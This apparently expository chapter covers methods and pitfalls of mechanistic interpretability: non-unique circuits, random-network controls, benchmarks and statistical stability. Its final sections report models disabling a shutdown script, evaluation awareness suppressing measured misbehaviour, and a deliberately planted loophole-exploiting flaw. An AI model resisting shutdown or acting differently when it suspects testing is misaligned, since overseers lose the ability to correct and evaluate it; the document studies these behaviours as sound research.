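As Méloux and colleagues raised the number of units per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. The number of explanations fell when they trained one network to compute several gates at once, up to four, perhaps because such a network has fewer spare units. Since language models perform thousands of tasks with the same weights, the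 counts from single-task networks may not apply to them. A somewhat larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

### Two name circuits that share 96 connections

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that could do the Mary and John task. They found one circuit with a learned mask, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and share only 96.

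When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. This counts against their conclusion that several mechanisms for the task exist side by side and are all active in normal operation. The second circuit works when nearly everything else is inactive, but it can't take over when only the first is removed. It may need the connections it shares with the first, or other parts of the model may interfere with it.

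They also report that only 11 connections were found by all 20 such searches, and treat this as evidence against a shared core. But 20 random sets as large as the ones the searches found would almost certainly have no connection in common, and these 11 alone gave the right name over 90% of the time. Just three of them, leading from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output, gave the right name 86.7% of the time.

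The head in this tiny circuit is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. Since the three connections give the head no information about where to attend, it probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. This gives the right answer by a cruder procedure than the one Wang and colleagues traced in the full model. So a circuit that performs a task well on its own may not show how the model performs it.

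Some of the variety comes from requiring too little of the circuits. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that when circuits only had to choose the right name, the two least similar ones shared 6% of their combined connections. When circuits had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%. The stricter requirement narrowed the choice considerably but still left more than one circuit.

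### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

If two circuits differ, the model may be doing two different things, or the search may have made arbitrary choices. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The correct next word was the sixth word. Because the task is the same whatever the words are, the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing it.

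They made four sets of prompts, ranging from rarer to more common words, and a fifth in which words occurred at their natural frequencies. They then ran ACDC on three fresh samples from each set in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed by word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same set shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different sets. This small difference was statistically reliable in all five models. In every model but the smallest, circuits for rare words were also larger than circuits for common ones. An analyst who ran the search only once on each kind of word could easily have reported that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

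To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five sets, added those found for only one set, and measured how much accuracy rose on every set. If the added connections handled rare words in particular, they should help much less with common ones. The measure was

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other sets}}{\text{gain on the set they came from}}$$

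In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own set and by 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model. Only 1 to 2% of these supposedly special connections appeared in all three runs on their own set, and circuits from different runs did equally well on one another's test prompts. Most of the differences between circuits therefore seem to be due to chance in the search.

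The connections common to all five sets recovered only 14 to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. Connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% in the models above 70 million parameters. Interchangeable routes would explain this. If ACDC keeps one of two equivalent routes for some sets and the other for the rest, neither route is common to all five, even though every working circuit includes one of them.

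In a further experiment that did not depend on the circuits, the researchers copied the model's internal state at the last word of a prompt in one set into a prompt from another. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and about as often across sets as within them.

Two results could point to some specialisation among the circuits. In the largest model, circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the common-word circuits. The added connections also kept an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own set. The advantage disappeared when the researchers ablated with zeros instead, so they regard it as a by-product of the original ablation. But ablating with zeros left the circuits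 in the three largest models close to chance, so there was hardly any difference left to detect. A slight specialisation therefore remains possible.

### Scoring connections or components

The way researchers score a circuit determines whether such differences are visible. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections the search selected. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. If a search selects 3 of a head's 100 outgoing connections, source-level scoring keeps all 100.

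Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the connections common to all five sets at both edge level and source level. In the largest model, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a difference of 85 points. Even in the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. Source-level scoring can therefore make a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It supports the claim that a set of components is sufficient, but it doesn't test the specific connections between them.

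### Could the method have found a real difference?

A procedure that cannot detect differences in function would also have concluded that the 75 circuits work alike. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word, as before, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised. Ablations carried out beforehand confirmed that, in six of the models, copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers depended on MLP layers.

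The same procedure then found a clear difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared on average 79% of their combined connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and the average transfer efficiency was about −6%. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use largely separate parts, but two that overlap inside a pretrained model would be harder to tell apart.

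The researchers repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement, where transfer efficiency was 94 to 99%. This time, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and transfer between rare and common words was usually better in the opposite direction, so neither earlier pattern seems to be general.

Other differences in the input may matter more than word frequency. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares variants of the same task and found that circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs. Some of these failures may come from weak circuits rather than different mechanisms, so a failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one. The circuits were found with EAP-IG, which recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy in the larger models tested by Bayat Makou and colleagues, at the circuit sizes ACDC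 needed.

### "Scar", "Simba" and subsets of twelve neurons

Similar doubts apply to small groups of neurons. In the *Lion King* demonstration from Cammarata's essay, which changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", removing the 18 neurons cut the probability of "Scar" to 24%, while removing 18 random ones left it at 91%. This is good evidence that the 18 neurons affect the answer, but it doesn't show whether all 18 are needed or whether removing another group would have had as large an effect.

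Yavuz addressed both points in the second study, which used two-step questions and three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons because the 32-billion-parameter model did not fit in the available memory, so the results neither confirm nor refute Goodfire's demonstration.

One of the questions was "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" Replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?") made the models rank the intermediate answer, "Simba", above the final answer, "Scar". Across all questions and models, such patches reversed the ranking in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

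Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that reversed the preference had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. Across all the questions, the smallest subset had one to eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each reverse the preference.

These results needn't mean that the model has two separate mechanisms. Suppose four neurons each lower the margin by 1 when patched, and their effects add up. If the margin starts at 1.5, patching any two reverses the preference, so the first pair and the second pair each suffice. If it starts at 3.5, all four are necessary. The difference comes from the starting margin, since the neurons have the same effects in both cases.

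Yavuz's data fit this account. The effects were close to additive, and separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast is uncertain. A different test might also give larger groups. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

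The selected groups were much more specific than the nearly constant neurons in Yavuz's first study. When the question was reworded, the subsets ranked in almost the same order by effect. On other questions, the group typically lowered the margin by only 9 to 18% of its normal size, compared with 152 to 189% on its own question. But copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by 85 to 92%, so much of the effect may come from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba". The subsets are also the smallest only among the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected, and other neurons in the model might have worked as well.

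### Stable algorithms with changing parts

Perhaps a circuit's exact parts don't matter, as long as every version carries out the same procedure. Biologists use the term "degeneracy" for cases where structurally different elements perform the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues take the term from Edelman and Gally (2001). In the genetic code, for instance, the triplets GAA and GAG specify the same amino acid. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus are a similar case in the brain.

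The parallel is still unproven for language models. In the animal, each structure has been shown to do the job when the other is gone. Repeated searches of a language model could find different circuits because the search is unstable, because a single mechanism can be pruned in several equally good ways, or because the model has several independent routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence supports the first two explanations and is only compatible with the third. Testing the third would require ablating several of the circuits in the same model.

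There is better evidence that an algorithm can persist while its components change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the name circuit through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost roles, and larger models used more components, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. That algorithm differed from the one in GPT-2.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tried to detect such agreement without describing the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is closer, the score is

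$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

A score of 0 means that a model's own variant was either always or never closer to it than the other model was, and a score of 1 means that the comparison could not distinguish the other model from a variant.

They first tried this on transformers they had built to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the designs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Models with the same design had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On the name task, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which fits the earlier findings about their algorithms.

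The first experiment is more convincing because Sun and Toneva knew the algorithms. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in architecture and training data, so their representations might have differed even if they had solved the task the same way. The variants of these models also depend on published circuits, and an error in those circuits could carry over into the score.

Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could describe a single circuit in their networks. Researchers who find the same algorithm in two models may therefore have chosen the same description twice when others also fit. A description that recurs across models is more convincing if it predicts experimental results that the alternatives get wrong.

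### Claims that survive

When several explanations pass the tests, a claim still holds if it is true of all of them, just as the average of two numbers that add up to 10 is 5 whatever the numbers are. For example, "these connections are enough to produce the right name when we replace everything else with averages" still holds if we find a second set of connections, because the first set is still enough. "Patching these 12 neurons makes the model prefer Simba" also holds. Both claims describe the result of an intervention without ruling out that other parts could produce the same result.

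Some claims about the procedure can also hold when the evidence does not single out one circuit, such as the claim that GPT-2 uses repetition to choose a name, whichever heads detect the repetition. Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour. The rival explanations must still agree on the relevant prediction, however, and two circuits that work equally well on ordinary sentences may fail on different unusual ones.

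The evidence does not justify calling a result "the circuit" for a task, or drawing two common inferences from it. A component missing from the circuit may still play a part in the behaviour, because the search may have kept an equivalent route instead. Two different circuits may also implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the reverse case, in which Franco and colleagues (2026) found the same head in the name circuit carrying different signals for different sentence patterns. A list of components therefore can't show whether two computations are the same.

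Describing a circuit more coarsely makes it more stable but less specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers contained mostly the same parts from one example of a task to the next, but circuits for different tasks also shared many of those parts. Circuits made of neurons distinguished the tasks better but changed from example to example. Repeated searches may therefore all find that a certain MLP layer is involved without telling us much about the task.

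Researchers can check how much a circuit depends on arbitrary choices by repeating the search on new samples and testing each circuit on the other samples. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the connections that most runs select. But repeated runs of one method can all be biased towards the same solution. Researchers can search more directly for a different circuit by penalising the connections already found, as Chen and colleagues did.

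## Controls and known answers: checking that a method can fail

Several searches can agree and still be wrong in the same way, so analysts also need cases where they know in advance what a method should find. In some cases there is nothing to find, so any finding is a false alarm. In others, engineers have built a circuit into a network, and the method should recover it.

### A dead salmon in the scanner

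*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes a well-known false positive in neuroscience. The researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, a task they later gave to human volunteers. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a signal that changes with the task. Without a correction for the number of tests, the analysis showed clusters of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column. The clusters disappeared when the researchers applied standard corrections.

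A scan has about 130,000 voxels. If a researcher accepts any result that chance alone would produce once in 1,000 tests, about 130 voxels will pass even if none responds to the task. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, each voxel must pass a threshold of 0.05/130,000, or about 0.0000004. Similarly, if a researcher searched the 36,864 hidden neurons of GPT-2 small for one that responds to legal language, for example, about 37 would pass the one-in-1,000 threshold by chance.

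Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the study with changing how researchers think about these corrections. Murphy, in *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, reports that some researchers thought the corrections were too strict and likely to hide real activity, and that Bennett suggested publishing results both with and without them. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson reported in 2016 that, even after correction, common tests for clusters of voxels gave too many false alarms.

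### Explanations as estimates

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem and needs a similar reform. They regard an explanation as an estimate from a limited number of runs of the network. A paper should therefore state the estimate's uncertainty and which alternatives the evidence excludes, as a clinical trial does for the effect of a drug.

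To do this, the analyst first has to choose the questions an explanation must answer, the candidate explanations, and a measure of error. The best candidate $e$ is the one with the lowest average error

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ predicts}\big)\right]$$

where $q$ is one of the chosen questions and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. In the usual test of faithfulness, the candidates are sets of connections, and the only question is what the network outputs when everything outside the set is ablated.

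Méloux and colleagues use a tiny network to show why the choice of interventions matters. Its input is 0 or 1, two parts $A$ and $B$ each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Three circuits pass the usual test perfectly: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. But if the analyst sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, so only the circuit with both parts survives. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

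They also propose a test against chance. The analyst applies the same method to $B$ randomised versions of the network (here $B$ is a number of versions) and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised versions that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If an analyst makes 20 randomised versions of a network and all of them score lower than the real one, $p$ is $1/21$, about 0.048. The test is practical for large models because randomising a trained model's weights doesn't require training a new one.

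But a low $p$ shows only that the method's score is higher than random weights would explain, which could be true of many rival accounts of the same network. To support one account over another, the analyst still needs a question on which their predictions differ. Méloux and colleagues do not ask for such tests in exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

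The first well-known test of this kind in machine learning examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's answer. Méloux and colleagues recount that Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised a classifier's weights and found that the maps could still look plausible. A map that highlights the outline of a bird may therefore depend more on the picture than on what the classifier has learned about birds.

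Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the corresponding test on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with several altered versions:

- In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals.
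- In another, they did the same but kept the trained token vectors.
- A third was the model as it stood before training.
- As a control, they kept the trained weights but fed in fresh random noise at every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

The researchers trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features per autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature. In the largest model, descriptions of features from trained and random networks scored about equally well, while those from the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse than the trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear gap. At least in larger models, a high average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has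 found something the model learned.

Another measure did separate them. Heap and colleagues examined how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models it stayed lower, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, so a wide spread suggests an abstract feature only if the feature also has an accurate description.

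Méloux and colleagues tested probes in the same way. They trained a linear probe on each layer of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random copies. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that there is none, and on the sentiment test the trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers. Still, an analyst who compared the probe only with guessing would have overstated what BERT's layers contribute.

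A circuit search that ranks connections and keeps the highest-scoring ones will return a circuit from any network, including one that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues reached perfect interchange accuracy on random language models by using flexible alignments, and Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in a layer whose weights they had randomised. Interventions alone therefore don't guard against a false explanation if the analyst has trained the alignment or direction to make them succeed.

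### Structure that comes from the input

The salmon's active voxels were noise, and a second scan would probably have shown different ones. A probe on a random network, however, succeeds because the information is really there. The network still gives each word its own vector, and the average of these vectors over a review retains a good deal of information about which words occurred. A linear probe can then learn that "terrible" goes with negative reviews. Testing more reviews would only confirm the probe's success, and no correction for the number of tests would remove it.

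Sparse autoencoders may be right about random networks for a similar reason. Suppose an input is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists how strongly each feature is present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer that multiplies $x$ by random weights $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is a sum of the same few features along new directions. An autoencoder that recovers them has described the activations correctly. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations look sparser than their inputs, and they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

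A positive result on a random network is an error only for some claims. "This layer contains information about sentiment" can be true of both a trained network and a random one, but "The model has learned to work out sentiment by this layer" requires a difference between them. The fault in these cases is using a measurement of what a layer contains to conclude what the model has learned. This is simpler than the problem to which Méloux and colleagues trace most failures of interpretability, which is that the evidence fits several explanations.

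Their third experiment shows how to measure the difference. They trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, and scored them by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average location. The token vectors alone gave about 0.45. When the researchers randomised all the layers but kept these vectors, the last layer gave about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear. Most of what a probe reads at the last layer was therefore already in the token vectors. Those vectors are also learned in training, so the model did learn some geography, but mostly in the vectors rather than in the layers after them, where a probe of the last layer would seem to place it.

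### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random components or directions | Any part of the layer would have given the same result | The chosen parts may only be more active |
| Components matched for layer, number and activation size | The result comes from size or position | Differences in properties nobody matched |
| Shuffled labels | The probe or search can fit any labels | Whether the information comes straight from the input |
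| Untrained network | The inputs and architecture are enough to produce the result | Whether the trained network uses what it learned |
| Held-out inputs | The explanation fits only the examples used to find it | Kinds of input that nobody tested |
| Repeated extraction | The result depends on one sample or one random start | A bias that all runs share |

Random components are the most common control in circuit papers, but this test is often too easy to pass. Yavuz's twelve nearly constant neurons passed it because zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. Neurons with equally large activations would have been a fairer comparison, since zeroing them changes the layer's output by a similar amount. Gong and colleagues used a matched control when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

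Training a probe on shuffled labels tests the probe rather than the network. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so a linear probe trained on 500 sentences can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its accuracy on those 500 sentences is therefore not evidence about the network. On new sentences, a probe trained on shuffled labels does no better than chance. But this control would not have exposed the problem with the film reviews. The real labels are related to the words, so even a probe on a random network does better with them than with shuffled labels.

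An analyst can also randomise part of a network, such as a single layer, to test what that part adds. Randomly rotating the activation vectors mixes the units together but preserves all the information available to a linear probe, so it can be used to test claims that individual units are special. Bolukbasi and colleagues made essentially this comparison when they showed annotators random directions in BERT.

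### How much circuits vary between samples

Repeated extraction has been studied most thoroughly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using EAP, EAP-IG and related methods. The tasks were the name task, subject–verb agreement and choosing a later year.

They first measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small by patching it exactly, rather than estimating it with EAP. A connection's effect varied across sentences, typically with a standard deviation of about half its average. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

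Averaging over many sentences reduces this variation, but the small errors that remain can change which connections are chosen for the circuit. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and the circuit can include only one. With 100 sentences and a standard deviation of half the average, each measured average is typically off by about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the weaker connection will have the higher measured average in about 39% of samples. When a search ranks thousands of connections, many near the cut-off will be this close.

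To measure the result, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original one with replacement, as in the test of neuron descriptions by Yan and colleagues, and repeated the search on each. They also tried new data from the same broader source and paraphrased prompts. Overlap below is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in either:

| Change between searches | Average overlap | Inputs where circuit and model give different answers |
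|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same data | 0.561 | 44% |
| New data from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 connections each with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 connections. Resampling the same sentences changed the circuits more than rewording the sentences did, which seems odd, but the averages don't cover the same tasks because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement task. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that circuits are robust to wording.

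Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. On the name task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one variant's overlap with the most typical circuit was 0.071. The circuits were so small that this figure corresponds to one shared connection out of 14, and every circuit for this task gave a different output from the model on at least 69% of inputs. Circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour would be expected to differ from each other, so a better test of stability would compare only circuits that do reproduce it.

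Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. At an overlap of 0.8, two circuits of 100 connections share about 89 of them. This average is worth reporting, but it doesn't show that a circuit is accurate, because a search that always selected the same connections, whatever the model, would score a perfect 1.

Some of the variation comes from the estimates and not from the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of it to a shortcut in EAP-IG, which multiplies the total change in a signal by the average slope along the way. This treats the signal as if it changed evenly. Suppose the signal goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, and the margin rises one-for-one with the signal up to 0.9 and then stays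 flat. With one slope per half, EAP-IG gives

$$1 \times \frac{1 + 0}{2} = 0.5$$

although the margin rises by 0.9. Their method, CEAP, weights each slope by how much the signal changes in that part of the path:

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

They split the data for each task into separate samples of 1,000 sentences and ran CEAP and EAP-IG on four of them. The CEAP circuits overlapped at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits and were about as faithful.

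Better estimates did not remove the differences between sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a circuit separately for each of 1,000 sentences. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Noise in the search can't easily explain this sharp a split. They conclude that there may be no single circuit that covers a task people can phrase in countless ways. But low overlap alone doesn't establish that the two groups work differently, because circuits with low overlap were interchangeable in the word-frequency study by Bayat Makou and colleagues.

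### Programs compiled into transformers

Controls can reveal false alarms, but researchers need networks with known circuits to find out what a method misses. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) builds such networks from programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. It calculates weights that carry out the program. One example program outputs, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled transformer marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages these values by attending equally to all tokens so far.

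When a network is built from a program that a person wrote, the correct explanation is certain, but the network is unlike a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) report in *INTERPBENCH* that most of the weights and activations in such networks are zero, and that none of their features are in superposition. A method could do well on them just by ignoring the zeros, which would not help with GPT-2. These networks also have the tidy design of a human-written program, which is one reason Lindsay preferred to test tools on networks whose workings nobody knows.

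### Networks trained to contain a given circuit

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to combine known circuits with realistic weights. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the name circuit. For every transformer, the researchers assigned each step of the program to a head or layer, then trained the network so that its output changed under interchange interventions as the program's would.

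A network can meet this requirement even if parts outside the circuit affect its output. For example, it could compute $3x + 2$ correctly in the assigned part while two other parts add $x$ and $-x$. The additions cancel, so the network passes, but patching only one of the two parts changes the answer. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also patched the parts outside the circuit during training and penalised any change in the output. They trained until the networks passed both kinds of test on all validation inputs.

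The known answer is still slightly uncertain. Only parts inside the circuit affected the output when the researchers used mean ablation, but some parts outside it also did when they used zero ablation. The training penalises outside parts only for contributions that vary, so they can still supply a constant that the network needs. As with Yavuz's neurons, whether a part counts as outside the circuit depends on the kind of ablation used.

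Gupta and colleagues scored each method on 16 of these models by how well it ranked the true circuit's connections above the others. ACDC clearly beat a method that learns a mask over whole components ($p \approx 0.0004$). If we pick one score from each method at random, ACDC's is higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, based largely on hand-traced circuits, had shown no clear difference. Plain EAP did poorly, while EAP-IG and ACDC were statistically indistinguishable. The team takes this to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 models may be too few to reveal a moderate difference.

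The researchers describe the benchmark as a worst-case test, reasoning that a method that fails on such simple networks won't succeed on large ones. This is plausible for many failures, but not all. The models had unusually small gradients, perhaps because the researchers had trained them to perfection, and this may have handicapped gradient-based methods. Success on the benchmark is an even less reliable guide to performance on large networks, because each model performs only one task. A search never has to separate a circuit from thousands of others that share its parts, as it would in a language model.

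### From benchmarks to ordinary models

MIB, the 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, is closer to practice because it includes ordinary language models such as Llama-3.1 8B, but nobody knows the right circuits in these models. A method that scores well on them has found components that reproduce the behaviour, which is a weaker result than recovering a known design. EAP-IG's near-perfect score on the name task in Qwen-2.5 is a result of this weaker kind.

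The other half of MIB tests methods for finding where a model stores a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the carried digit in addition. Distributed alignment search, which trains directions for this purpose, did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vectors. This negative result is useful because the methods are tested by intervening on the variable, and good descriptions of the features can't influence the outcome.

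In the competition that followed, three teams entered eight circuit methods. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes two ways of combining methods. One merges the scores that several methods give each connection, such as by averaging them or taking the lowest. The other uses EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for a slower, more precise search. Both improved the results, and merging scores from several methods, including the slower search, worked best. Averaging can reduce errors that differ between methods but not a bias they share.

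The gains on variables need more caution. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that only one team entered this half, and that its non-linear methods improved the scores substantially. Non-linear alignments also allowed Sutter and colleagues to match an algorithm to random networks. A higher score might mean that the method has found a variable that the model stores non-linearly, or that the method computes the variable itself. Running the same method on the same architecture with random weights would help tell these apart, since a score that stays high there can't come from anything the model has learned.

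## How much trust a given use requires

No circuit explanation passes every check completely, so whether one is good enough depends on how it will be used. A researcher who follows a wrong lead may lose only a few days' work, but relying on a wrong assurance could put a harmful model into use. The four claims about mechanism were that information is present, that the network uses it, that a component performs a stated operation, and that the parts are organised in a stated way. Some uses need only the first claim to hold, and one needs more than all four.

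### Leads and bugs

An explanation that only needs to suggest a hypothesis requires at most the first claim, because the researcher will test it separately. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and others, December 2025) describes such a case. While using sparse autoencoders to study why language models make up facts, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across some features that seemed to be active on names the model had learned facts about, and others that seemed to be active only on names it hadn't. This suggested that models represent whether they recognise a name. When the researchers steered models with these features, the models made up answers instead of saying "I don't know", or said "I don't know" to simple questions.

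The steering result holds even though another autoencoder might not have produced the same features. Google DeepMind adds that many steering vectors could change how often a model says "I don't know". The steering result was more interesting because the search that found the features was unrelated to refusing to answer.

Some researchers also hope to learn about the world from models trained on scientific data. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in such a model as a hypothesis about the subject of the data. The hypothesis needs a test outside the model, because a model can predict data well without reproducing the process that generated them.

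Finding a bug rarely requires more than the first claim either, if the analyst can confirm the bug in the model's behaviour. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes an exercise at his company, Anthropic. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools.

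This doesn't show that the tools were necessary. Google DeepMind admires the exercise but points out that the teams had access to some obviously suspicious documents from the model's training. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search. Measuring what the tools add would require comparing teams that differ only in whether they have them.

Sometimes the text a model writes while working on a problem is enough to explain its behaviour. Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority, and once the prompt stated that shutdown came first, it always complied. A model determined to avoid shutdown would probably have kept resisting, so changing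 the prompt tested the explanation as well as fixing the problem. The outside group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally despite the clearer prompt, so the explanation may be right for Gemini but not for other models.

### Changing a behaviour

To change a behaviour, an analyst needs a limited version of the second claim, that intervening at a certain place changes the behaviour without unacceptable side effects. The analyst doesn't need to know what operation a component performs.

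The best-known recent case concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's tests unexpectedly found that its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and it then chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector associated with this awareness from the model's activations:

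$$h \rightarrow h - \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researchers derived the most effective vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. With the awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than this simple vector.

The 8% has two possible explanations. Subtracting the vector may have removed the model's suspicion and shown how it otherwise behaves, or the vector may have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the result. Google DeepMind favours the first explanation but considers the second important to check. An analyst could do so by subtracting the same vector on ordinary tasks that give the model no reason to suspect a test. If misbehaviour rose there too, the subtraction would be doing more than removing suspicion.

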